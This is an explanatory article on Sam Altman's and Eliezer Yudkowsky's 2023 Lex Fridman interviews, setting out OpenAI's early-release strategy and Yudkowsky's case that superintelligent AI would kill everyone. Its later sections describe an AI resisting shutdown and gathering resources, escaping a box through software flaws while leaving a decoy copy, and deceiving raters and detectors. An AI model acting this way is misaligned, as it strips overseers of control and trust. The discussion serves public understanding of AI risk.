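# Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Lex Fridman Podcast, March 2023

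## The two interviews and the month they appeared in

In late March 2023 the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American programme of long interviews, published two conversations about artificial intelligence five days apart. Episode 367 featured Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had just released the language model GPT-4. Episode 368 featured Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The two disagreed about whether people can learn to make AI safe by building it. Altman thought they could, provided the mistakes come early and stay small. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because the first bad mistake with a sufficiently capable system would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

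The two men did not debate. Each talked to Fridman alone, Altman went first, and neither episode has an opponent in it.

### The host and his guests

Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who in March 2023 held a research post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had earlier studied how drivers behave in semi-autonomous cars. He started the show in 2018 as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast and renamed it after himself in 2020. Manolis Kellis, an MIT professor, describes Fridman as a listener with no agenda to push. Several journalists have described the same manner as soft, and as the reason technology executives like going on the show. Both descriptions fit these two episodes, which run for hours and let each guest lay out a whole position without anyone assigned to challenge it. Fridman did ask Altman to "steel man" Yudkowsky, meaning to give the strongest version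 of a view he does not hold, but when Altman pointed listeners to one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, Fridman did not press him for the argument in it. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* also records Fridman saying in his introduction that he is honoured to have got to know Altman and several colleagues at OpenAI, "on and off the mic".

Altman's company launched as a nonprofit at the end of 2015, with Elon Musk among its founders. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm with capped investor returns because it could not raise enough money otherwise. By February 2023 its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Altman came to the interview as head of the company that had brought this kind of AI to the general public, and its newest product was less than a week old.

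Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000. He also founded the web forum LessWrong, where much of the early argument about dangerous AI took place. He had been working on the problem for well over a decade before OpenAI existed.

### GPT-4 and how OpenAI made it

OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth. But the report also shows that GPT-4 solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems, and it warns that the model still "hallucinates", meaning that it invents facts and presents them as true. Altman had been playing down expectations, and Fortune (2023) quoted his tweet calling the model "still flawed, still limited". OpenAI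 removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its service for developers in October 2026.

The first stage of making such a model is pre-training. The developers collect an enormous amount of text, show the model a stretch of it, and have it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Then they adjust the model's internal numbers to make its next guess a little better, and repeat this on a vast scale. To predict text well, the model has to learn a lot about what the text describes. But the result, which OpenAI calls the base model, is awkward to use. OpenAI's announcement explained that the training text contains right and wrong solutions to math problems, good and bad reasoning, and a great range of ideologies, so the base model may respond to a question in ways far from what the user wanted. Unless the prompt is carefully worded, the model may not even treat a question as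 something to answer.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the simplest version, which Altman describes to Fridman, people choose the better of two outputs from the model, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of output they prefer. He says that this takes remarkably little data, and that OpenAI understands the science of it less well than the science of pre-training.

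OpenAI tested the model before and after RLHF. The base model and the finished one did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the exam results came from pre-training. On a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the finished model was much better. The base model's stated confidence matched how often it was right, but the later training made that match worse. RLHF seems mostly to have changed how the model uses what it had already learned.

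OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and, by Altman's account, spent the following months testing it and trying to improve its behaviour. More than fifty outside experts probed it for weaknesses. OpenAI added a further reward for refusing harmful requests, using GPT-4 itself to classify what was harmful. The company reported that the model responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but conceded that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the restrictions, still worked.

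The company also made a claim about foresight, which bears on whether anyone can know what a system will be like before building it. It fitted a curve to small models,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

in which C is the computing power used in training, L is the final loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), c is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants. The small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve still predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. A similar method worked for most of a set of programming problems. It did not work for everything. On a task called hindsight neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. So OpenAI could forecast the quantity it was training the model to reduce, and some abilities that went with it, while others remained hard to predict.

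Outsiders could check little of this in detail. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing both competition and safety.

### The words both men use

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. For GPT-4, that meant fairly modest things, such as answering the question the user asked and declining to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Altman is referring to this kind of behavior when he calls GPT-4 OpenAI's most aligned model yet. Yudkowsky uses the same word for the problem of aligning a system much more intelligent than the people working on it.

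*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Neither guest has a precise test for it. Altman tells Fridman that GPT-4 is definitely not an AGI, but he relies on intuition, saying that a science fiction novel with GPT-4 as its AGI would be a bad book. Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. In a February 2023 interview, he said that humans were much more general than chimpanzees but far from fully general, and that it was unclear whether ChatGPT was more or less general than a chimpanzee.

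*Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Altman gives only a minimum requirement, that the system be able to add significantly to scientific knowledge. Yudkowsky's standard is much higher. He requires the system to beat every person, and human civilisation as a whole, at every kind of thinking. He compares it to a chess engine. A human who thinks he has found a better move than the engine's is wrong, and the same would be true of anyone who thought he had a better answer than a superintelligence on any subject.

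*Timelines* are estimates of how long it will take until AGI exists. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years. The two questions are separate, so someone can expect AGI within a few years and still think takeoff will last a decade. Altman lays them out for Fridman as a grid, with AGI coming soon or late and takeoff running fast or slow. Fridman and Altman use the terms loosely, though, first speaking of a fast takeoff as a matter of days and about a minute later using a year as the short end of the grid.

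### From the first recording to the second episode

Altman says in the conversation that it is Monday and that the launch was on Tuesday, six days before, which puts the recording on 20 March. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023) came out on Saturday 25 March.

During Altman's interview, Fridman mentioned that he would also be interviewing Yudkowsky. So when Altman comments on Yudkowsky's view, he is responding to years of published writing. He had not yet heard Yudkowsky's answers in episode 368, and nobody brought him back to reply to them.

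Between the two episodes, an open letter became the main AI news of the week. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to set up the institute, which campaigns for more regulation of AI. Its web page dates the letter 22 March, but the press took it up on 29 March. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By then the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count on the institute's page later passed 31,000.

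The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every major developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, enforced by independent auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, marks to identify AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm. It quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that this point had come.

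Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define what level of power was too much or explain how anyone would verify a pause. He also reported the first objections. The computer scientist Andrew Ng called a moratorium "a terrible idea" because it would be unworkable unless governments stepped in, and their involvement would be harmful. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thought that the letter fed the hype about AI and distracted from harms already happening. On that view, Altman and Yudkowsky were both arguing about the wrong problem.

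The letter's position was somewhere between those of the two guests. Its signatories shared Yudkowsky's view that the laboratories were racing towards something they could not control. But like Altman, they assumed that people could work out how to make such systems safe, and that the laboratories needed more time and supervision. Neither OpenAI nor its partner Microsoft had commented when Kahn's report appeared. Altman could not discuss the letter in his interview, which he had recorded two days before the earlier of the letter's two dates.

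The Yudkowsky interview, Fridman's *#368* (2023), followed on Thursday 30 March. It was one of a run of long appearances Yudkowsky made that spring. The first was *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), on the cryptocurrency show Bankless on 20 February. In April he talked with Dwarkesh Patel for four hours in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. That interview opens with Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine, and in it Patel tries out one reason after another why AI might not kill everyone.

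### What the episodes spend their time on

The chapter marks Fridman publishes with each episode show roughly how much of each conversation concerns the risks of AI. The count below includes the chapters whose titles refer most directly to those risks. For the second episode, the chapters come from the show notes to Lex Fridman Podcast *#368*.

| Episode | Length | Chapters counted | Time | Share |
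|---|---|---|---|---|
| 367, Altman | 2 h 28 min | AI safety; AGI; Fear | 44 min | 30% |
| 368, Yudkowsky | 3 h 22 min | AGI alignment; How AGI may kill us; Superintelligence | 102 min | 51% |

The real difference is larger than that, because much of Altman's "AI safety" chapter is about what a chatbot should refuse to say, who should decide, how to write a good prompt, and how GPT-4 is changing programming. Only part of the "AGI" chapter is about Yudkowsky's argument and the speed of takeoff; it also covers programmers' jobs, chess and machine consciousness. The "Fear" chapter lasts two minutes. Yudkowsky's count is probably too low, because it leaves out sixteen minutes on whether to open-source GPT-4 and eight on when AGI will arrive. Including them raises his share to about 63%.

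The rest of Altman's interview is largely about running a company. It includes eighteen minutes under "Political pressure", twelve on truth and misinformation and eight on Elon Musk, with shorter segments on Microsoft, OpenAI's change from a nonprofit and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank that month. Yudkowsky's interview covers evolution, consciousness and aliens. It also has a 52-minute chapter on how AGI may kill people, which is longer than Altman's three risk chapters combined.

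## Altman's position: learn by releasing AI early

About 54 minutes into episode 367, after Altman described a future in which AI cures diseases and makes everyone richer, Fridman pointed out that this future depends on an AI that does not try to get rid of people. He said that Yudkowsky thinks it is almost impossible to keep an AI aligned as it becomes superintelligent, and asked Altman to steel man that view and say how much he disagreed.

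Altman answered the second request first, saying there was "some chance of that". He gave no number, and it is not clear whether "that" meant the failure of alignment or the death of all humans, since Fridman had mentioned both. Altman said people had to treat the possibility as real or they would not put enough effort into solving the problem. He thought researchers would have to discover new techniques.

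Altman offered one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, on why alignment is so hard, as the steel man instead of building his own. He called the post well reasoned and worth reading, though he disagreed with a lot of it. He said that he could not pick out a single case for AI danger, and that some of Yudkowsky's work was hard to follow or had "quite significant logical flaws". He did not name the post or say what the flaws were. Listeners inferred that he meant "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, which fits his description well.

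A listener who posted notes on the episode complained that guests on Fridman's show routinely ignore requests to steel man something, and gave Mark Zuckerberg as another example. The complaint seems fair in this case. Later in the interview, Altman said he often asks people to steel man someone they really disagree with, and finds it remarkable how many won't even pretend to try.

In episode 368, Yudkowsky told Fridman that he would rather have people describe his view accurately than steel-man it. Someone who builds a steel man tends to use premises he finds plausible himself, and may drop the ones the original argument depended on. By that standard, Altman did well to send listeners to Yudkowsky's own text, but they still could not tell which step of the argument Altman rejects.

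### The argument for early release

Altman disagreed first because many forecasts about AI had turned out wrong, both about what the systems would be able to do and about which parts of making them safe would be hard. If forecasts are this unreliable, people can't work out the safety problems in advance and have to find them in real systems. OpenAI can't find them all by itself, he argued, because whenever it releases a model, outsiders discover strengths and weaknesses that its staff could never have found. He said the creativity of the world will beat any team of testers he can hire. He therefore wanted OpenAI to release its systems early, while they are weak and mistakes do little harm, even though this means releasing things that are "deeply imperfect". His example was ChatGPT's bias at launch, which he was not proud of but thought GPT-4 had much reduced.

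Some mistakes are too serious to make even once. Altman wants to limit the number of situations that people must get right the first time, but a listener objected in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* that this would not be enough unless the number fell to zero.

Altman thought older safety researchers saw things differently because they did much of their formative work before people believed in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and certainly before people believed in language models. He did not think they had updated that work enough. He agreed that theory has a real role, but wanted it developed in a tight feedback loop with what people learn from the technology. Yudkowsky disputes the claim that the older work is out of date. In the interview, Altman objected to when the researchers had formed their ideas, but did not name a conclusion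 that an update would overturn.

Early release is also meant to give everyone outside the company time to adjust. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which OpenAI published on 24 February, a month before the interview, that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. He expected it to let people and policymakers understand what was happening, experience the benefits and harms themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. He told Fridman that it would be really scary for the world to have nothing for years and then get a very powerful AGI all at once. He knew that many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's releases were "really bad", but said that even they conceded some benefit.

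Altman used Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed ten days before the recording, as an example of how slowly institutions adjust. Twitter and banking apps had let depositors pull out their money much faster than in the 2008 crisis, and he thought the people in power had not realised how much had changed. He called this a "very tiny preview" of what AGI would bring.

All this assumes that OpenAI can undo a release that goes badly. Altman told Fridman that it can, because it can take a model offline by turning off the API, the service through which outside software uses the model. That works for a model on computers that OpenAI controls, but not for one that other people have downloaded. Altman was certain that there would soon be many capable open-source models with few or no safety controls.

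Altman presented early release as a policy that could change. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that the upside of AGI is so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable. But he added that the balance of good and harm from releases could shift, for example if they helped malicious actors or sped up an unsafe race, and that OpenAI would then significantly change its plans. Altman had shared a draft with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A reader of Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* took the condition to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop and reassess. That may be right, but Altman set no threshold and left OpenAI to judge when the balance had shifted.

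### Why he wants AGI soon and takeoff slow

When Fridman raised the danger of a fast takeoff, Altman asked him which corner of the grid of timelines and takeoff speeds was safest. Fridman guessed that starting now would be safer than starting in twenty years, and that a longer takeoff would be safer. Altman agreed, and said that OpenAI makes its decisions mainly with that scenario in mind.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
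|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | The "most likely good world", which OpenAI tries to bring about | Altman is "very afraid" of this |
| AGI late | Harder to get, in his view | Altman is "very afraid" of this |

Altman's preference for a slow takeoff follows from his belief that people learn safety by working with real systems, because they need time to learn from one system before the next arrives. His reasons for also wanting AGI soon are much less obvious, and he hardly explained them to Fridman. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he had written that shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate, presumably because fewer companies are competing to build AGI now than will be later. They also seemed to him more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

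A compute overhang is existing computing power that an AI developer could suddenly put to use. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader imagined everyone stopping work on AGI for ten years while chips kept improving. Whoever then worked out how to build AGI might be able to run it on a small cluster, or even a laptop. The owner of a large data centre could run a far bigger version at once, and takeoff would be fast. If the first AGI needs nearly all the computing power anyone can assemble, its successors have to wait for new chips and buildings.

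Another reader in the same discussion thought this was backwards. If AGI came very soon, developers would have spent far less on computing than they could, so the overhang would be large. The two readers were imagining different scenarios. In one, research stops for ten years and then resumes, while in the other it continues but takes ten years to succeed, with laboratories using new chips as they arrive. Altman's argument works against the first scenario but has little force against the second, so it is a reason not to halt research while chips keep improving, but only a weak reason to hurry.

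Altman later sought money to manufacture more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that such plans weaken his own case, since more chips mean more overhang. Commenters on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, from earlier in 2023, were surprised that he called short timelines safer, and one suggested that nobody could do his job without believing something like that. That may be true, but it concerns his motives and does not address the overhang argument.

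The grid also explains an odd Twitter post from 3 February 2023, in which Altman said Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The post appears in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI* (2023). Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

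Altman also wrote that Yudkowsky might someday "deserve the Nobel Peace Prize" for this. The article in Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) treats the remark as adding to Yudkowsky's pain, which is understandable, since he had said on a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI was founded. But the compliment also follows from Altman's belief that the world is safer if AGI comes soon. On that view, someone who brought AGI nearer has done the world a service, whatever his intentions.

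### What he concedes and what he fears

Altman told Fridman that he did not think anyone had yet found a way to align a "super powerful system". OpenAI had RLHF, which worked at the current scale, but he was not sure it was mostly an alignment technique, since so much of what it does is make a model easier to use. Two months earlier, he had described the worst outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us", as Bove reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (2023).

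His doubt about what to call RLHF is part of a larger claim. People talk about alignment and capability as if they were independent, he said, when in practice they are very close. RLHF and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, both sound like safety work, and both help to make models more capable. Better capabilities help with alignment in turn. If he is right, nobody can finish the safety research first and build the powerful systems afterwards, because the research needs the systems. He had written in February that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. (A reader on LessWrong asked which work he meant.)

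Fridman asked Altman which model people would one day remember as the turning point. Altman picked ChatGPT, and said that the underlying model mattered less than its usability, which came from RLHF and the interface. RLHF, which OpenAI uses for alignment, had therefore also helped turn a little-known kind of software into the fastest-growing product he knew of. Such progress can bring AGI closer without anyone learning how to control it.

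Altman's answer is that alignment should improve faster than capability. He told Fridman that he cared about this and thought OpenAI had made reasonable progress on it with GPT-4. But neither quantity has a unit, and *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* raises the question of how anyone could compare the two.

When Fridman asked how AGI might go wrong, Altman said it would be crazy not to be a little afraid, and that he sympathised with people who were very afraid. He worried about disinformation and economic shocks on a scale that nobody has prepared for, which could happen without superintelligence or a machine that wakes up and tries to deceive people. For instance, he said that we wouldn't know if language models were already steering much of the conversation on Twitter, and he called that a real danger. He suggested regulation, or using more powerful AIs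 to detect the problem, and wanted people to start trying many things soon.

This example is awkward for his position, because a company learns from its releases only if somebody notices the harm they do, and he expected nobody to notice this one.

He was more hopeful about competition. He expected different organisations to build many AGIs that do different things, and thought this was good. He thought any future in which one person controls AGI would be really bad. When Fridman asked whether a superintelligent AI could succeed at the central planning that had failed in the Soviet Union, Altman expected it to do better than the Soviet planners had, but he was drawn to the idea of a hundred or a thousand AGIs arguing with one another in something like a liberal democracy. He then wondered whether the arguing could happen inside a single system. He admitted that competition could push companies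 towards a result that none of them wanted, which he called "the Moloch problem". In response, he pointed to OpenAI's cap on investors' profits and his belief that "the better angels" in the companies would win, since nobody wants to destroy the world. Yudkowsky would agree that nobody wants to, but he argues that people can destroy the world without wanting to.

### His view since 2023

In April 2023, Altman said the pause letter lacked most of the technical detail about where the world needed a pause. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. A month later, TIME reported, he signed a joint statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He had never denied that risk, so signing committed him to little new. The statement took no position on early release.

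By his second interview with Fridman, in March 2024, Altman sounded less sure that people's better angels would prevail. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said he expected remarkable systems by the end of the decade and "a giant power struggle" on the way to AGI.

Altman talked to the economist Tyler Cowen before a live audience in October 2025 (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He said most people who think about AI danger fall into two camps. Some fear that bad people will use AI to do great harm, and others fear that a misaligned AI will take over the world on purpose. Altman found it scarier that AI might take over by accident. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might slowly persuade everyone of something without intending to. Cowen replied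 that in his experience as a professor people are hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

This is the Twitter worry of 2023 on a larger scale, and it has the same problem. If everyone's opinions change gradually, nobody is left unaffected to warn the others. The worry is also hard to reconcile with his hope for many AGIs, since the danger he described comes from everyone talking to the same one. He still wanted to distribute the power widely. The good future he thought most likely was one in which OpenAI puts "a really great superintelligence" in the hands of everybody and people work out how to improve the world with it.

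His view had changed more on how much to delegate to AI. In 2023 he was excited about AI as a tool in human hands rather than a system that "goes off and does its own thing", and said it would still be a huge win if nobody ever built AGI and the tools only made people much better at what they do. He later told Cowen that it would be to his shame if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that AIs might mostly run one of its divisions within a few years. He said most systems need no oversight, but an AI agent with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts might need it. When Cowen asked what to do about an agent that rents its computers in a half-rogue country, where nobody can simply turn it off, Altman did not know.

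Altman had built OpenAI's strategy around a slow takeoff. But in a later interview in India, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, he said that takeoff was going faster than he had originally expected and that superintelligence was not far off.

Altman had partly foreseen this. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he expected even a slow transition to speed up in its final stages, and wrote that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate "to slow down at critical junctures", if only to give society enough time to adapt. He did not say how they would recognise those junctures.

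## Yudkowsky's case that advanced AI will kill everyone

Altman expected AI developers to recognise the moments when they needed to slow down. Yudkowsky thinks the moment that matters will look like all the others until it is too late. He never gives Fridman the argument from start to finish, and the conversation wanders off to consciousness and aliens and back, but it rests on five premises:

1. Training selects an AI for its outputs. It does not give the AI a goal that anyone has chosen or knows.
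2. Nobody can read the AI's goals inside the network.
3. A mind that learned from human text need not be human inside.
4. A system much smarter than its makers can act before they notice.
5. There is one critical try. The first failure to align such a system kills everyone, so nobody learns from it.

The notes for Yudkowsky's episode link to two works behind his argument. "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list, fills in several steps that he skips in conversation. *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a 1966 book by the biologist George Williams, is about evolution, which is Yudkowsky's main evidence about what training does.

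### What training leaves inside the network

Developers adjust a model's internal numbers using a procedure called gradient descent, and nobody writes a goal into the model. Yudkowsky compares the procedure to natural selection, which kept whichever genes left the most copies of themselves. It produced people who wanted food, sex and company, and who had no idea of genetic fitness until biologists worked it out. Those desires used to produce descendants, but now that people have contraception and ice cream, they often don't. "AGI Ruin" concludes that even optimising hard for a simple, exact target need not produce a mind that cares about it.

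Yudkowsky also likes an example from the debate that Williams's book belongs to. Some biologists had expected animals in crowded conditions to evolve to have fewer young, for the good of the group. Experimenters later bred flour beetles by repeatedly choosing the groups with the smallest populations. The beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs and larvae, which met the experimenters' criterion but was not a solution a kind person would have thought of.

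These cases show that selecting for results can produce a creature with aims of its own, but not how often that happens or how much an AI's aims would differ from the intended ones.

Developers could correct a bad goal if they could see it, but a trained network consists of what "AGI Ruin" calls "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. Its outputs don't reliably show its goals either. Yudkowsky told Fridman about a parent who had fed a child green potatoes and described the symptoms to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot recognised solanine poisoning and said to call an ambulance. The parent replied that they couldn't afford one, and that if it was the child's time to go, that was God's will. The chatbot's main answer was then that it could no longer discuss the subject, but the replies it suggested for the user to click included "please don't give up on your child". The same words could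 come from a model that cares or from one that has only learned how caring people write.

"AGI Ruin" argues that better tools for looking inside a model would help less than one might hope. If developers train a model until a detector for bad intentions finds none, they select partly for better intentions and partly for bad intentions that the detector misses.

Fridman suggested that the training text might carry something deeply human into the model. Yudkowsky called the text a shadow of humanity. He said an alien who studied it would learn a great deal about what people are like inside without becoming a person. Similarly, a mind that gradient descent finds by rewarding good predictions of the next word need not become human. He compared such a mind to an alien actress whose ability to play any human role tells the audience very little about what she wants offstage.

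A listener new to Yudkowsky's work objected that the training method should matter less than the data. Different procedures for finding the highest point of a function usually find the same point, the listener argued, so a system trained entirely on human material should come out "extra human". Another listener replied that these procedures find a nearby peak, and which one they find depends on where they start. Two very different minds might predict text equally well, so developers can't tell from successful imitation which one they have. This uncertainty is enough for Yudkowsky's premise, but his conclusion that the mind will probably be alien also depends on his claim that human minds are a tiny part of a vast range of possible minds.

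### Why almost any goal would be dangerous

Another listener thought the interview's worst omission was that Yudkowsky never properly explained why an AI with odd goals wouldn't leave people alone. "AGI Ruin" does not explain it either; he says at the start that he assumes readers already know the argument, called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version in 2008.

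An AI that plans how to bring about almost any result has reason to avoid being switched off, since that would make the result less likely. It also has reason to get more computing power, energy and money, since these make the result more likely. Nobody has to program in a survival instinct or a love of power. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot sent for coffee: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He adds that his institute tried and failed to define an agent that would let people shut it down without also trying to get itself shut down.

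People then die as a side effect. They use land and energy that the AI could use, and they might build a competing AI. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither loves nor hates you, and you are made of atoms it can use for something else.

The argument depends on the AI being a planner. A program that answers a question and stops has no obvious reason to resist being shut off. "AGI Ruin" accepts that weak, passive systems may be safe, but argues that they will be too weak to protect the world from a dangerous system built by someone else. It also argues that people will keep building systems that plan because those are the useful ones.

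### Fridman in the box

Yudkowsky wanted Fridman to feel what it would be like to be the AI, so he asked him to imagine being kept by aliens in a small box connected to their internet. In this scenario, Fridman was made of code, could copy himself, and thought far faster than the aliens. Yudkowsky had to try several times to keep him on the subject.

The size of the gap is easiest to see with a definite number. If Fridman thinks a million times faster than the aliens, time passes like this:

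| Outside the box | Inside the box |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 11½ days |
| 1 minute | almost 2 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | about 2,700 years |

He first has to get out of the box. He could try to persuade an alien to help, but he would wait nearly four months for an alien to say a ten-second sentence. Looking for a flaw in the aliens' software is much quicker because no alien has to do anything. Once he finds a flaw, he can copy himself onto their computers and leave one copy in the box so that the aliens don't notice he has escaped.

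Then Yudkowsky asked what Fridman would do with his freedom. Fridman is a gentle person and did not want to hurt the aliens. But Yudkowsky supposed that the aliens had factory farms, which Fridman found horrible and wanted to close. Fridman could spend subjective centuries planning how to do it. The aliens would lose an important part of their economy before they had finished a meeting about the strange activity on their network.

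A second listener wondered why a being made of code, with an effectively unlimited lifespan, would be impatient. Fridman wouldn't need to be impatient to act quickly, because the farms stay open while he waits and each hour gives the aliens another chance to discover him.

The box makes Fridman faster than the aliens, but Yudkowsky also wanted him to imagine being smarter. His example was an air conditioner. If someone sent the plans back a thousand years, a good craftsman could follow every step and still be astonished when cold air came out, because the machine relies on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody knew then. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from later in 2023, he uses the chess program Stockfish. He can't predict its moves, because then he would play as well as it does, but he can predict that it will beat you. This is why he doesn't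 think he owes anyone a detailed story about how an AI would kill people, though critics keep asking for one.

The experiment assumes that Fridman and the aliens want different things. The listener who expected AI to be extra human noticed this and proposed putting the box in a human world instead, with a sped-up copy of the mathematician John von Neumann inside, or perhaps hundreds of copies. The listener thought the copies surely wouldn't kill everyone because they disagreed about factory farming, since they would see the people outside as their own kind.

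That seems right about the killing, and it shows that the box alone can't support the conclusion that everyone dies. Yudkowsky has to get the alien motives from his premises about training. But in the listener's version, the people outside still have no say. A von Neumann who hates factory farms would close them whether or not the slow humans agreed, and they would have to hope he was right about everything else too.

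Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap. Thinking a million times faster does not make cement set or cells divide faster, so a mind in a box would spend most of its subjective time waiting for the physical world. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence could order custom biological molecules from commercial laboratories and use them to build much faster machinery of its own. Nobody has built anything like this, so here he is relying on his expectation that a much smarter mind would find a way.

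### One try, and judges who can be fooled

Yudkowsky thinks aligning a superintelligence is possible. In the TED talk, he says people could probably do it with unlimited time and retries. In "AGI Ruin", he says they could probably do it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work.

Yudkowsky used the 1956 Dartmouth College project to show Fridman what normally happens when researchers have no textbook to work from. Its organisers proposed to make significant progress on artificial intelligence in a single summer, and they were wrong by decades. That did no harm, because the field could fail, find out why and start again. Yudkowsky says that if a system is much smarter than its makers, the first failure kills them. He does not deny that people learn from weaker systems, but he argues that a weak system behaves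 well partly because it has no alternative. Developers need to know what it will do once it could get away with behaving differently, and they can't test that safely.

The interview's other important argument is about the verifier, the person or system that judges an AI's output and so decides what training rewards. Training can reward only what the verifier can recognise. If you ask a model for the cube root of 148,877, you can check its answer by cubing 53, and only the right answer gets the reward. If you ask for a plan to align a superintelligence, you reward the plan that convinces you, which may be sound or may be plausible but false. With enough training, the model gets better at winning your approval. "AGI Ruin" makes the same point about human raters, whose errors are regular enough for a model to learn. A model that has learned them exactly will earn more reward by exploiting them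 than by being honest.

The listener who supplied the cube root thought this was too gloomy. In this listener's example, the Wright brothers ask an AI how wings produce lift, and it might give them only the part of the explanation that satisfies them. They would still be better off, and their next experiments would lead them to ask for the rest. Another listener found Yudkowsky inconsistent, since he thinks people could solve alignment given enough time, and checking a solution should be easier than finding one.

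The Wright brothers could find the missing part by crashing a glider. The verifier argument is strongest where people can't learn from a failed test in this way, so it relies heavily on the claim that there is only one try. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky can say that human researchers working slowly are not trying to deceive one another, whereas a model might be, but then his argument depends on the model already having aims of its own. Whether a weaker AI could help align a stronger one depends largely on whether the model has such aims.

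### What he had got wrong

Yudkowsky began the interview by admitting that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had expected this technology to get. He had thought that progress would come from a series of discoveries like the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4, ending in one that produced something clearly general. Instead, he guessed, OpenAI had used much the same design as GPT-3 with perhaps twenty times the computing power, and the result was on the threshold of general intelligence. He worried about GPT-4's successors, and about how hard it would be to turn back once the economy relied on one of them. He did not expect GPT-4 itself to cause a catastrophe.

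He told Fridman that he had also been wrong about neural networks, having doubted for years that they would get this far. In a 2008 essay he mocked the idea that a network would be intelligent because brains are networks too. A reader of *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a critical post about his Bankless interview, defends the essay. The reader argues that Yudkowsky only denied that sharing one feature with the brain guarantees sharing its intelligence, and that the design of the network does matter a great deal. That is a fair account of his logic, but it doesn't make him a good forecaster, since the people he was mocking had bet on the method that worked.

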